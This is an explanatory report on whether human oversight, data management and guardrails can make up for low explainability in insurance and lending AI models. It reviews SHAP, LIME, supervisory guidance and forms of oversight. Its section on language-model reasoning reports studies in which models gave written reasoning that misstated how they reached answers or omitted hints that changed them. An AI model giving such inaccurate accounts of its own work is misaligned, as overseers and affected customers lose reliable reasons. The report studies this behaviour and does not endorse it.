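# Making up for low explainability in AI systems with human oversight and data management

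## What explainability is and what people use explanations for

Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain an AI model's output, such as a price or a refusal, to another person. Many of the most accurate models are hard to explain. Banks and insurers use some of them anyway, and their supervisors (the public authorities that oversee them) have begun to accept that other measures, mainly human oversight and data management, may partly make up for low explainability. Whether these measures can do so depends on what an explanation is and what people use it for.

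Car insurers usually set prices with a generalised linear model (GLM), a formula that multiplies a base rate by one factor for each fact about the customer, such as the driver's age, the car's age or the region. It is called linear because the factors add up on a logarithmic scale. Anyone with the table of factors can work out a price by hand and see which fact raised it.

*Tab-TRM* (Padayachy, Richman and Wüthrich, 2026) compares a neural network with such a formula on a standard public data set of about 678,000 French motor policies. The GLM has 50 adjustable numbers and the network has 14,820. Both predict how many claims a policy will produce, and they are scored by Poisson deviance, which measures how far the predictions fall from the actual claims (lower is better). On policies that neither model had seen, a flat rate for everyone scores 25.445, the GLM 24.102, and the network 23.589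 when the predictions of ten separately trained copies are averaged. The network's improvement over the flat rate is therefore about 38% larger than the GLM's. Even a 1% cut in deviance may matter financially across a large portfolio, according to *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026), and the network's deviance is about 2% lower than the GLM's.

But nobody can work out the network's price by hand. The network turns each of the nine facts about a policy into a list of 28 numbers, then revises an internal working state eighteen times, with every fact feeding into every revision. None of the 14,820 numbers is the price of being young. The diagnostics that Padayachy and colleagues run on the network show roughly which facts line up with a prediction, but they don't give a price for each fact. People call a model opaque, or a black box, when nobody can trace its outputs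 back to understandable rules or inputs.

The gain in accuracy is not guaranteed, though. In *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026), a different network beats a different GLM on the same French data by only about 1%. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts, 2023) compares seven models on four insurance data sets and finds that a plain network often does no better than the GLM. The best model for predicting claim numbers was a network that corrects the output of boosted decision trees, and even that had almost no lead on the Norwegian data. So it makes sense to ask whether a firm needs an opaque model before asking what could make up for its opacity.

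### Explainability, interpretability and matters of degree

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors, distinguishes explainability from interpretability, two terms that many people use interchangeably. Explainability is the extent to which a human can find out why a model produced an output. Interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand how the model's inner workings produced it. An interpretable model is also explainable, since anyone who can follow its workings can give the reasons for its output. But an explainable model may not be interpretable, since someone may be able to describe an opaque model's behaviour and give some justification for an output without following the computation.

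The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the two words almost the other way round. In its 2023 definitions, explainability concerns how a system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. A bank that follows NIST and a supervisor who follows the FSI can therefore agree on the same wording but mean different things by it.

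Neither property is all or nothing. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect a supervisor assessing a model to conclude something like "yes, to a certain extent", with the threshold depending on the use and on who is asking. They also cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. By that standard, nobody can hold even a 50-number tariff in mind, although a patient reader can still check any single price line by line.

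Explanations can also cover either a whole model or one output. A global explanation describes the model's general pattern (older cars cost more to insure, up to a point). A local explanation identifies what drove one result. Developers, validators and supervisors mostly need global explanations, while a customer who has just been refused needs a local one. A GLM supplies both from the same table. Opaque models take extra work to explain in either way, usually with a separate method that produces a post hoc explanation after the model has given its output.

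Holvoet and colleagues built a global explanation by fitting a generalized linear model to imitate their neural networks. This gave them a readable tariff table that keeps much of what the networks had learned. An insurer that charges the table's prices is using a readable model, but one that charges the networks' prices and shows people the table is giving them only an approximate description of a model that nobody can read.

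### Three methods on one loan

The three best-known post hoc methods for explaining single outputs are SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. A made-up loan model shows how each works. It has two inputs, income and existing debt, in thousands of pounds. The score is 20 plus income minus debt, with 15 points off if debt is more than 40% of income, and the lender approves anyone who scores 40 or more. The formula is given only so that the reader can check the arithmetic. In their general form, the methods feed a model inputs and collect its outputs without looking inside it.

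An applicant earns 30 and owes 15. Debt is half of income, so the penalty applies. The score is 20 + 30 − 15 − 15 = 20, and the lender refuses the application.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the score among the inputs by comparison with a reference. Suppose the reference applicant earns 45 and owes 10, for a score of 55. SHAP accounts for the 35-point difference between this score and the applicant's by swapping in the applicant's figures in every possible combination.

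| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 45 (reference) | 10 (reference) | 55 |
| 30 (applicant) | 10 (reference) | 40 |
| 45 (reference) | 15 (applicant) | 50 |
| 30 (applicant) | 15 (applicant) | 20 |

Swapping income first lowers the score by 15 points, and swapping debt next lowers it by another 20. If debt is swapped first, it lowers the score by 5 points and income lowers it by 30. Neither order is more correct, so SHAP averages them, attributing −22.5 points to income and −12.5 to debt, which sum to the total change of −35. Real applications average over a group of reference applicants, and twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so the software usually works from a sample.

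LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) generates slightly altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to closer copies. In a simplified version with four copies, each has income and debt 2 thousand higher or lower than the applicant's. The penalty for high debt applies to all four, and the fitted formula adds one point per thousand of income and subtracts one point per thousand of debt. If the copies are instead 6 thousand higher or lower, the penalty no longer applies to the two with a debt of 9 thousand. The formula then subtracts 2.25 points per thousand of debt and still adds one per thousand of income. Debt now counts more than twice as much as income, although the applicant and the model have not changed.

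A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision. With a debt of 10, the applicant would score exactly 40 and get the loan. With the same debt and an income of 37.5, the penalty would disappear and the score would be 42.5. The change in debt is smaller in pounds (5,000 against 7,500), but the change in income is smaller as a percentage (25% against 33%). Someone has to choose which measure to use, and the customer will probably never know that a choice was made.

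### Five limits

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of such techniques, and the toy loan already runs into most of them.

An explanation may be inaccurate, meaning that it doesn't match what the model did. For example, the narrow LIME fit misses the 40% rule, even though that rule took 15 points off this applicant's score.

The second is instability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, found that LIME and SHAP give stable explanations of a simple linear classifier, but that their explanations of a small neural network vary considerably between neighbouring inputs. They also tested a method that highlights the pixels that matter in an image. A slight alteration to a photograph of a dog moved the classifier's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but changed the explanation drastically. These results are old, but part of the instability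 comes from how LIME works. It draws a fresh set of altered copies on every run, so its explanation can differ from one run to the next (*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, 2024). Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also question whether an explanation should be more stable than the model it describes. In the toy model, an applicant who earns 30 loses 15 points when debt rises just past 12, so an accurate explanation should also change abruptly there.

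Explanations may also fail to generalise. Near this applicant, debt counts for more than twice as much as income. For somebody who earns 90 and owes 15, far from the 40% rule's cutoff, the same kind of fit gives income and debt equal weight.

The lack of any ground truth is probably the deepest of the five. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) compares four explanation methods on the same person, model and data. One version of SHAP put a heavy weight on the first of the twelve inputs, while a method based on counterfactuals picked out the ninth. No further checking could settle which was right, because there is no mathematically unique way to say how much each input of a complicated function contributed, and every method depends on a choice of what "contributed" means.

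The last limit, that a misleading explanation can look plausible, follows from this. If the reference applicant in the SHAP example is replaced with one who earns 32 and owes 8, for a score of 44, income accounts for −2 points and debt for −22. The refusal, which was mostly about income with the first reference, is now almost entirely about debt. A lender that expects a complaint about its treatment of low earners could choose the second reference without stating anything false. This is the core of Bordt and colleagues' argument. They think post hoc explanations are useful where everyone wants the same thing, as when developers debug their own model, but fail where the party giving the explanation has a reason to make its decision look incontestable. A refused loan is their standard example.

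In *Explainable AI Policy*, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) go further and would treat post hoc explanations as at most a last resort wherever a decision affects someone's rights, health or safety. They run a company with its own method for building explainable models, so they have a commercial interest in this position. Still, their claim that policy documents rarely distinguish readable models from post hoc approximations is easy to check by reading a few such documents.

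### A language model's written reasoning

Language models seem to avoid the problem of low explainability because they can write out their reasoning in plain sentences before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. An insurer that uses such a model to assess a claim can ask for the reasons and get several fluent paragraphs.

A model's written chain of thought is itself output, so it may not show how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for a faithful explanation. The answer must depend on the stated steps, and the steps must include every critical cause and be sound as reasoning. Chains of thought often fail to meet these conditions. In one of the paper's examples, researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. They found a mix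 of something like a lookup table and ordinary calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

Most of the numbers come from hint tests. A researcher adds a suggested answer to the question and, in cases where this changes the model's answer, checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Barez and colleagues report that it did so about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 openly available reasoning models and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Using a keyword count, Young also found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working text but only about 28.6% of the final answers. This gap matters more for customers because the final answer is usually the part they see.

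Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests of faithfulness confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. Any short text has to leave out most of what happens inside a model, and in some models more than half of the flagged chains are faithful by other measures. Zaman and Srivastava also found that models were much more likely to mention the hint when they were allowed more computation to answer. This is a good objection to the headline percentages, but an incomplete account can still fail someone who has lost a claim, because the factor it leaves out may be the one they would have contested.

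In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small language models estimate the chance of loan repayment, company bankruptcy and the lapse of professional licences. They then asked each model whether each input raised its estimate, lowered it or had no effect, and compared the replies with SHAP values. The best model agreed with SHAP on about 57% of inputs, where guessing would give 33%. These small models are now old and were not very good at the task, and SHAP is an unreliable benchmark for the reasons above. But the replies seemed to depend more on the names of the inputs (a word like "profit" sounds good) than on how the model used them, so a firm that filed those replies as its reasons would have been filing guesses about how the model reached its estimates.

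### Five jobs an explanation does

People usually want an explanation to help them do a job. The jobs below draw on what Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, Bordt and colleagues, and Witzel and colleagues describe, and different people do them. A reviewer checks a model's outputs, while a validator tests the model independently of the team that built it.

| Job | Question it answers | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
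| Finding errors | Did the model go wrong in this case? | Reviewer |
| Finding unlawful bias | Does a forbidden characteristic affect the outputs? | Validator, supervisor |
| Validating the model before use | Does it work for reasons that will continue to hold? | Validator |
| Giving reasons to the person affected | Why me, and what can I do about it? | Customer |
| Holding someone accountable | Who chose to rely on this, and on what grounds? | Supervisor |

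Finding errors is the most forgiving of the five. Suppose the applicant above really owed 1.5 and a clerk typed 15. The correct score is 48.5 and the lender should have approved the loan. Any explanation that draws the reviewer's eye to the debt figure will do, even if its weights are off. (Whether reviewers in fact catch more errors when they have explanations is a question for experiments.)

Bias is harder to detect from an explanation, because the input that carries it may look harmless. A proxy variable is an allowed input, or a combination of allowed inputs, that reveals a characteristic the model is not allowed to use. For example, a postcode can reveal ethnicity in a segregated city. An explanation may show that the postcode weighs heavily, but not what it stands for. To find that out, someone has to compare results across groups of people, which is possible without an explanation.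 Bordt and colleagues similarly argue that explanations are often redundant where an examiner can test a model's decisions directly.

Validators need a global view of a model because they have to judge whether it is conceptually sound, and high accuracy on past data is not enough to show that. Insurance supervisors worry, for instance, that an opaque model could underprice some risk for a long time before anyone notices, and that the loss would eventually appear on the balance sheet.

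Explanations for customers need to be the most accurate. Refused applicants may want to contest the decision or do better next time. If a lender tells someone to pay off £5,000 of debt when the refusal was based on something else, the advice is worse than no explanation. A rough hint is enough for a reviewer who can check the file, but the customer has only the explanation. Some laws also require firms to give reasons.

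Accountability is more about the model as a whole than any one output. Supervisors expect boards and senior managers to understand a model's limits well enough to challenge it, and to answer for the results. That is difficult when the firm has bought the model from another company. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the firms reported that they only partly understood the AI they use because they relied on other companies' models.

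### The measures that might stand in for an explanation

A governance measure is any rule, process or technical check that an organisation uses to manage the risks of an AI system. It becomes a compensating measure when the organisation strengthens it to make up for a weakness in another measure, which in this report is explainability.

Human oversight means people reviewing, correcting, monitoring or stopping an AI system. It runs from a clerk who checks individual refusals to a board that answers for the whole system. Data management, also called data governance, covers the controls on how a firm collects, labels and documents its data, on the data's quality and on how well they represent the people concerned, along with checks for bias in the results. A guardrail is a fixed limit on what a system may do or output, which software or a set procedure enforces. An insurer might, for example,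 let the network adjust the GLM's price by up to 10% either way and no further. (The insurance supervisors' own wording counts better data management as a kind of guardrail, but the two work differently: a guardrail caps the damage from an output whether or not the data behind it were any good.)

Residual risk is the risk that remains with all the measures in place. In a joint assessment, a supervisor or firm judges whether the measures together bring that risk low enough, instead of scoring each measure separately.

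## The case for making up for low explainability with other measures

*Artificial Intelligence Governance Principles* (2021) is a report by a group of outside experts, the Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics, set up by the EU's insurance authority, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA). It gives the group's views and not necessarily EIOPA's. The report recommends that insurers use explainable models wherever possible, especially where a model matters a great deal to customers or to the firm, and even if a more opaque one would perform better. But if the economic benefits of an opaque model clearly outweigh the risks, or if there is no alternative, as with image or speech recognition, it allows a firm to compensate with more human oversight and better data management.

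The experts want data management and statistical tests for discrimination as well as human oversight, because people checking individual cases may not correct for a biased model. A fraud-detection model, for example, tells claims handlers which claims to look at first, and a person still has to prove the fraud. But if the model learned from biased data, it may keep sending handlers to claims from one ethnic group. Even if the handlers check each of those claims properly, that group would still get more scrutiny than everyone else.

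They also apply the rule in reverse, so an insurer that lets software build and release models with little human oversight should make those models more explainable or strengthen other measures such as data management. Explainability is then one measure among several, and a firm can strengthen any of them when another is weak. US insurance regulators are moving towards something similar. Their latest draft guide lets examiners leave GLMs and other fixed, transparent models out of AI inquiries altogether, according to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026). The regulators reason that insurers already file their rates for review.

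In 2025 supervisors included the idea in their own guidance. It appears three times in the *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), published in July by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which has members from more than 200 jurisdictions. It appears twice in EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), published in August and addressed to national supervisors. Neither document creates new requirements. In September Pérez-Cruz and colleagues at the FSI extended the idea to banks and other financial firms.

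| Passage | Compensating measures | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EIOPA's expert group, 2021 | Human oversight and data management | Benefits clearly outweigh risks, or there is no alternative, or both |
| IAIS, paragraph 18 | Human oversight and/or data management | "In certain circumstances" |
| IAIS, paragraph 34 | Human oversight or data management | Explainability is inherently low, as in some systems for images, text or video, and the benefits justify it |
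| IAIS, paragraph 72 | Guardrails or human oversight | The desired explainability is out of reach, and the insurer documents the measures |
| EIOPA, paragraph 3.6 | Data governance or human oversight | A full explanation is impossible and there is no suitable alternative |
| EIOPA, paragraph 3.27 | Stronger guardrails and increased human oversight | Complexity prevents full explainability and there is no suitable alternative |
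| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | Risk management measures, data governance and human oversight | Performance is clearly better and the gap in explainability is limited |

The "or" probably means little. Six of the seven passages offer the measures only as examples, and IAIS and EIOPA both add that responsible use depends on a combination of measures. IAIS wants insurers and supervisors to assess that combination jointly. Even the 2021 report uses "or" in another chapter. Still, an insurer could cite paragraph 34 to defend assigning a reviewer to an opaque model and ignoring the data, and the fraud example shows why that would be a mistake.

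Human oversight is the only measure that appears in all seven passages. Paragraphs 72 and 3.27 list guardrails instead of data management. When Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise paragraph 72, they change "or" to "and" and give enhanced data management as an example of a guardrail, though the paragraph supports neither change.

The sources differ more on when other measures can make up for low explainability than on what those measures should be. A firm could satisfy the 2021 experts by showing either large benefits or the lack of an alternative. Paragraph 34 is based on the benefits, while EIOPA asks firms to show that they have no suitable alternative, which is harder to show. An insurer that sets prices from tabular customer data can always use a GLM, and EIOPA doesn't say whether a GLM that predicts slightly worse is still "suitable". IAIS adds that where the risks are high, insurers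 could consider a simpler model instead.

EIOPA also accepts other measures to make up for low explainability when an insurer cannot examine a model because the vendor protects its intellectual property. These measures include contract clauses, external audits and testing. The justification seems weaker here, since the vendor could explain more if it chose to.

### Proportionality, waivers and post hoc explanations

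Proportionality means less control where less is at stake. In IAIS's example, a tool that retrieves documents carries less risk than one that decides claim payouts. An insurer might therefore leave the retrieval tool unexplained and add no other measures. Compensation is for cases where the stakes are high enough that somebody wanted an explanation, and in those cases the overall level of control shouldn't fall. EIOPA blurs the distinction by putting paragraph 3.6 under proportionality, directly after a sentence about low-impact systems, so a hurried reader could take the whole paragraph as permission to do less.

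Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors grant waivers, which are permission to miss a standard, for complex models that fall somewhat short on explainability, depending on how risky the use is. In return, the firm would, among other things, make up for the shortfall with other measures. The researchers are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold. Supervisors might allow those only for certain kinds of exposure, or set a stricter minimum on the capital figure.

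A post hoc explanation is an attempt to raise explainability, so an insurer that adds SHAP values to a neural network hasn't yet compensated for low explainability with other measures. The SHAP values may still help its reviewers. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, published in the bioethics journal Hastings Center Report, argues that even approximate explanations can improve doctors' working understanding of an opaque system and make doctors and AI more accurate together. A firm can use both explanations and oversight, but it shouldn't count the same SHAP chart as both.

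### The argument in four premises

The supervisors state the idea without arguing for it at any length. The reasoning behind it seems to be this:

1. People value explanations for what they achieve.
2. Other measures can achieve the same things.
3. Those measures work without an explanation.
4. An opaque model is sometimes worth having.

If all four hold for a particular use, a firm may use an opaque model there, provided the other measures are strong enough. All four can easily hold for one use but not for another.

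### Whether explanations matter only for what they achieve

The best-known defence of the first premise comes from medicine. The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and that they have prescribed lithium for half a century though nobody is sure why it stabilises mood. Doctors had good reason to use both drugs because they worked.

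Plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from coming back, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that this theory was false. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, despite the theories that motivated them.

London accepts that explanations are a good guide in some fields. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know nearly all the relevant causes. Doctors know far fewer, so in medicine London would rely on measured accuracy instead. London would have regulators approve an opaque system for a specific task, after tests on varied data and trials against current care, and have hospitals keep checking it afterwards. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because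 the lost accuracy harms patients.

This argument is strong for treatments and diagnoses but weaker for lending. Doctors prescribed aspirin without knowing how it worked, but they could always tell patients that they were prescribing it to relieve pain. A borrower refused by an opaque model doesn't get that kind of reason. Lenders also have worse evidence than drug trials provide. They learn whether people repay only by lending to them, so they can't detect wrongful refusals unless they deliberately lend to some applicants their model would refuse.

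Others would reject the premise because they think a person who loses something by a decision is owed a reason, even if the decision is correct and the reason changes nothing. On this view, a court that always reached the right verdict but never explained it would still be treating defendants badly. London replies that people are protected from arbitrary power if institutions use a system only for tasks at which it has proved to be the best option. That seems to answer the general worry about power better than it answers an individual's demand for a reason. The premise is therefore safest where no individual would expect a reason, as when software sorts incoming post.

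### Whether other measures can do the same jobs

Explanations serve five purposes, and there are obvious other ways to serve four of them. A reviewer who reads the file can find errors, comparing results across groups can reveal bias, and tests on new data can validate a model. A firm can provide accountability by naming the people who answer for the model and recording why they chose it.

No other measure replaces giving customers the reasons for a decision. The closest is redress, and the 2021 expert group allows firms to make up for low explainability only with measures that keep them accountable, including through access to redress. An appeal can reverse a bad decision, but people who don't know the grounds have to guess what to contest. The loan applicant whose debt a clerk mistyped might well send in more payslips instead of correcting the debt figure.

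Measures that stand in for explainability can also miss problems that an explanation would reveal. In a well-known case, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The ranking matched the data because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved many of them. But a hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care would have turned away the people who needed it most. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read, which let them correct the weight on asthma.

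London thinks that the network in this example correctly predicted who dies under standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to answer a different question. So a hospital should work out which decisions its data can support and test the model on those. This kind of data management might have caught the problem, but somebody would have had to think of asthma, whereas anyone can see the odd weight in a readable model.

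### Whether the measures work without an explanation

Reviewers who get a refusal with a score and no reasons can either accept it, which adds nothing, or assess the applicant from scratch, in which case the model has saved no work. They also can't sensibly combine the score with what they know. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to add that themselves, but many may not know it is missing, and they can't see how the score is calculated to find out.

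Securities regulators similarly warn in their 2026 toolkit for supervisors that hard-to-interpret systems may make it difficult to spot unintended behaviour and trace the causes of incidents, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services*. If so, low explainability weakens the oversight meant to make up for it.

Supporters argue that a reviewer doesn't always need the model's reasons if there is another way to see the right answer. For example, someone checking a machine's reading of a handwritten form can look at the form. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, similarly finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but doesn't extend it to all medical AI that lacks explainability.

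The objection hardly applies to guardrails, because a cap on a price holds whether or not anyone understands the network behind it. It applies partly to data checks. An insurer can see that a data set contains no drivers over 70 without any explanation of the model, but knowing which inputs the model relies on helps when looking for proxy variables. With a bought-in language model, the insurer may not be able to check the training data at all. IAIS notes that several providers reportedly don't disclose it, which makes it hard for insurers to remove biases.

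### Whether an opaque model is worth having

EIOPA writes that there are "often" trade-offs between accuracy and explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want supervisors to recognise these trade-offs explicitly, though a footnote cites Canadian work that casts doubt on whether complex models always predict better. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth. She argues that simple models usually do about as well as complex ones on structured data, meaning tables whose columns have an obvious meaning such as age or income, once someone has prepared the data carefully.

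COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, but a model with three if-then rules, based on age, sex and number of past offences, has similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin also argues that readable models can end up more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed data set. But because the team could interpret its results, it found faults in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly.

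Opaque models have improved a great deal since 2018, and so have readable ones. The explainable boosting machine draws a curve for each input and adds up the values, so anyone can look up what a given age contributes. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares it with several opaque models at identifying people with heart disease from survey answers. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, and the best opaque model scored 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences under 0.005 as a tie. The readable model took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the best opaque one took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

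The choice of readable model can make a large difference to performance. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven data sets, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to each category the models predict. On one data set, logistic regression (a close relative of the GLM that insurers use) got 0.701 and XGBoost, an opaque model that combines many decision trees, got 0.716. On another, logistic regression got 0.358 and XGBoost got 0.974. A single decision tree got 0.932 there, and XNNTab, a neural network designed so that people can read what its parts respond to, got 0.955. XGBoost still beat XNNTab on six of the seven data sets, by 0.02 or less on five and by 0.064 on the other.

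According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), readable models that add up separate effects do well on tabular data, particularly small tables, but badly when the inputs matter mostly in combination. The made-up lender's rule against debts above 40% of income combines two inputs in this way, so a model with one curve for income and one for debt could only approximate it.

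Some readable methods also take longer to train. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 data sets and found that those designed to produce very short models took significantly longer. This hardly matters for a bank that trains a credit model once a year.

Credit scoring is one of the better cases for opaque models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, in which those that combine many models gained 3 to 5 points on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. Opaque models are still improving. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3, a recent neural network, beat CatBoost, the strongest of the established tree-based models, on 13 of 14 data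 sets on loan default. Both models are opaque, so this comparison doesn't show how far behind a good readable model would be.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow a model that falls short on explainability only if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. The heart-screening models would fail this test. The networks that beat GLMs by only 1% or 2% on French motor policies would probably fail too. A gain of 3 to 5 points in credit scoring might pass.

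However, the test's result depends heavily on which simple model the firm picks for the comparison. XGBoost's 0.974 is a large improvement on 0.358 but a much smaller one on 0.955. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also don't say how large a difference must be to count as significant. A supervisor could fix both problems by requiring a comparison with the best readable model the firm can build and by setting the margin in advance, as the heart researchers did.

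Rudin makes two proposals of this sort. The stronger would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are. The FSI's test is stricter than the ban in one respect, because it requires an opaque model to have a clear advantage, while a tiny one might be enough under the ban.

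A firm can also get some of the benefit of an opaque model without using it to make decisions. IAIS and EIOPA both suggest using complex models only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones. One credit-scoring method uses decision trees to find useful combinations of inputs, then adds them as extra terms to an ordinary logistic regression. This approach works as long as people can write down the patterns found with the opaque model. They usually can't do this for photographs, where even Rudin accepts that deep learning has a major advantage.

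### Photographs, loans and chatbots

Suppose an insurer uses a neural network to estimate repair costs from photographs of damaged cars. No interpretable model does this well, but an assessor can look at the same photographs and disagree with its estimate. The 2021 expert group thinks small claims may not need much human oversight, but wants it for claims above a set amount and while the system is new. The insurer can also let customers ask for a human assessor, who can give reasons as assessors normally do. All four premises of the argument seem to hold in this case.

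Even here, human reviewers aren't enough. Rudin describes a medical network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine, not anything about the patient's anatomy. A radiologist checking single images might have corrected some wrong answers without discovering this. An insurer whose photographs come mostly from one chain of garages could have the same problem, and the obvious way to find it is to check where the data came from.

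The case is much harder to make for loan applications. The data are tabular, so interpretable models are available and often nearly as good. Reviewers can't check a decision against the outcome, which won't be known for a few years, and applicants want reasons. The IAIS and EIOPA guidance covers insurance, and its main examples are images, text and video, so it lends little support to an opaque lending model even by analogy. The FSI's proposal doesn't depend on the type of data and could allow one.

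In lending, the best argument for making up for low explainability with other measures is that a more accurate model would approve some people whom a simpler one wrongly refuses, and a clear explanation is a poor substitute for the loan they should have received. But the lender should first see how much of the extra accuracy it can carry over to a readable model. For most loans, the accuracy that only the opaque model can provide is probably too small to justify using it.

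A chatbot built on a language model easily meets the fourth premise, because nothing simple can hold a conversation, but the third is harder to support. IAIS suggests that a person can validate outputs to catch false statements, but a customer reads a live chatbot's answer before anyone could check it. The insurer probably also bought the model, so it may have no way to examine the training data. Buying ready-made systems is popular among insurers in Ireland, for instance, according to Mondaq's *Central Bank Publishes First Insurance Newsletter Of 2026* (2026).

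IAIS's example of a chatbot explanation is a message that the chatbot is 85% confident in its answer about a policy, with an offer to connect the customer to a person. The message doesn't explain how the model reached the answer. It is useful only if answers with that label are right about 85% of the time, which the insurer can test, and if a person is available.

The insurer therefore has to rely mainly on guardrails. It can limit the chatbot to the company's policy documents and make it show the relevant clause with every answer. A customer who asks whether a burst pipe is covered can then read the clause without needing to know how the model found it. These guardrails help much less if the chatbot decides whether to pay the claim, because that also requires judging the facts. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues likewise expect that firms may have to limit language models to low-risk activities.

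### A model that is never wrong

Suppose a lender had a model that nobody could explain but that always predicted correctly whether an applicant would repay. A reviewer would have no errors to find. If the lender also knew that its predictions would stay correct, it would not need to validate the model either.

People would still be accountable for the lending decisions. Those who defined "repay" (for example, as no missed payment in two years) and those who decided how much risk the lender would accept can answer for their choices without knowing how the model works.

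Bias would remain too, because an accurate prediction can still rely on a factor the law forbids. EIOPA cites European Commission guidance under which car insurers may charge more for a bigger engine, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, but may not set prices by a driver's height or weight. Any of these factors could improve a prediction. Comparing men's and women's prices would show a difference in either case, but not which factor caused it. Removing weight from the data isn't enough if other inputs reveal it.

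The applicant would still want to know what to do next. The lender could offer a counterfactual explanation, such as that the applicant would have got the loan with £5,000 less debt. But a model that always predicts correctly who will repay may still be wrong about what would make somebody repay, just as the pneumonia network predicted survival correctly but was a bad guide to who needed care. The model would give a better rating to an applicant who cleared the debt by borrowing from a brother, though the applicant would be no better able to repay. Reviewers and data checks wouldn't help, since they look for mistakes and this model doesn't make any.

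## Human oversight of a model that cannot be explained

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how far it makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. By that standard, a reviewer who approves every refusal the system issues contributes nothing, even though the firm could truthfully report that a person looked at each case.

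### Five forms of oversight

The most thorough reviewers decide each case afresh. For example, a loan underwriter reads the application and makes a decision before looking at the model's output. Because the decision does not rely on the model, it does not matter that the model cannot be explained. But the model saves no work this way, and the decisions are only as good as the underwriter's judgment. This approach suits appeals and very large loans better than thousands of small ones.

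A human in the loop is usually a reviewer who sees the model's output beside the case file and approves or overturns it. Without the model's reasons, the reviewer can still check whether the inputs match the documents, whether the output breaks one of the firm's rules, and whether the file contains something the model never received, such as a letter about a long illness. The reviewer can't check whether the model weighted the inputs sensibly.

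A firm can also have people decide a random sample of cases again, without seeing the model's outputs, and compare the results. If 5% of the model's decisions are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain about ten errors, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. But sampling does nothing for customers outside the sample, and it often misses rare faults. If a fault affects one decision in a thousand, a sample of 200 has about an 82% chance of missing it.

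Other staff monitor only overall figures, such as the share of applications the model approves or the number of complaints, and can stop the system. They can see that approvals fell from 70% to 50% overnight without an explanation of the model's decisions, although one would help them work out whether the model broke or the applicants changed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that people who monitor a system need some signal that separates a bad action from one that is merely unusual. For purchased systems, whose code and training data insurers often can't examine, IAIS suggests considering kill switches, which shut a system down under conditions the insurer has set in advance.

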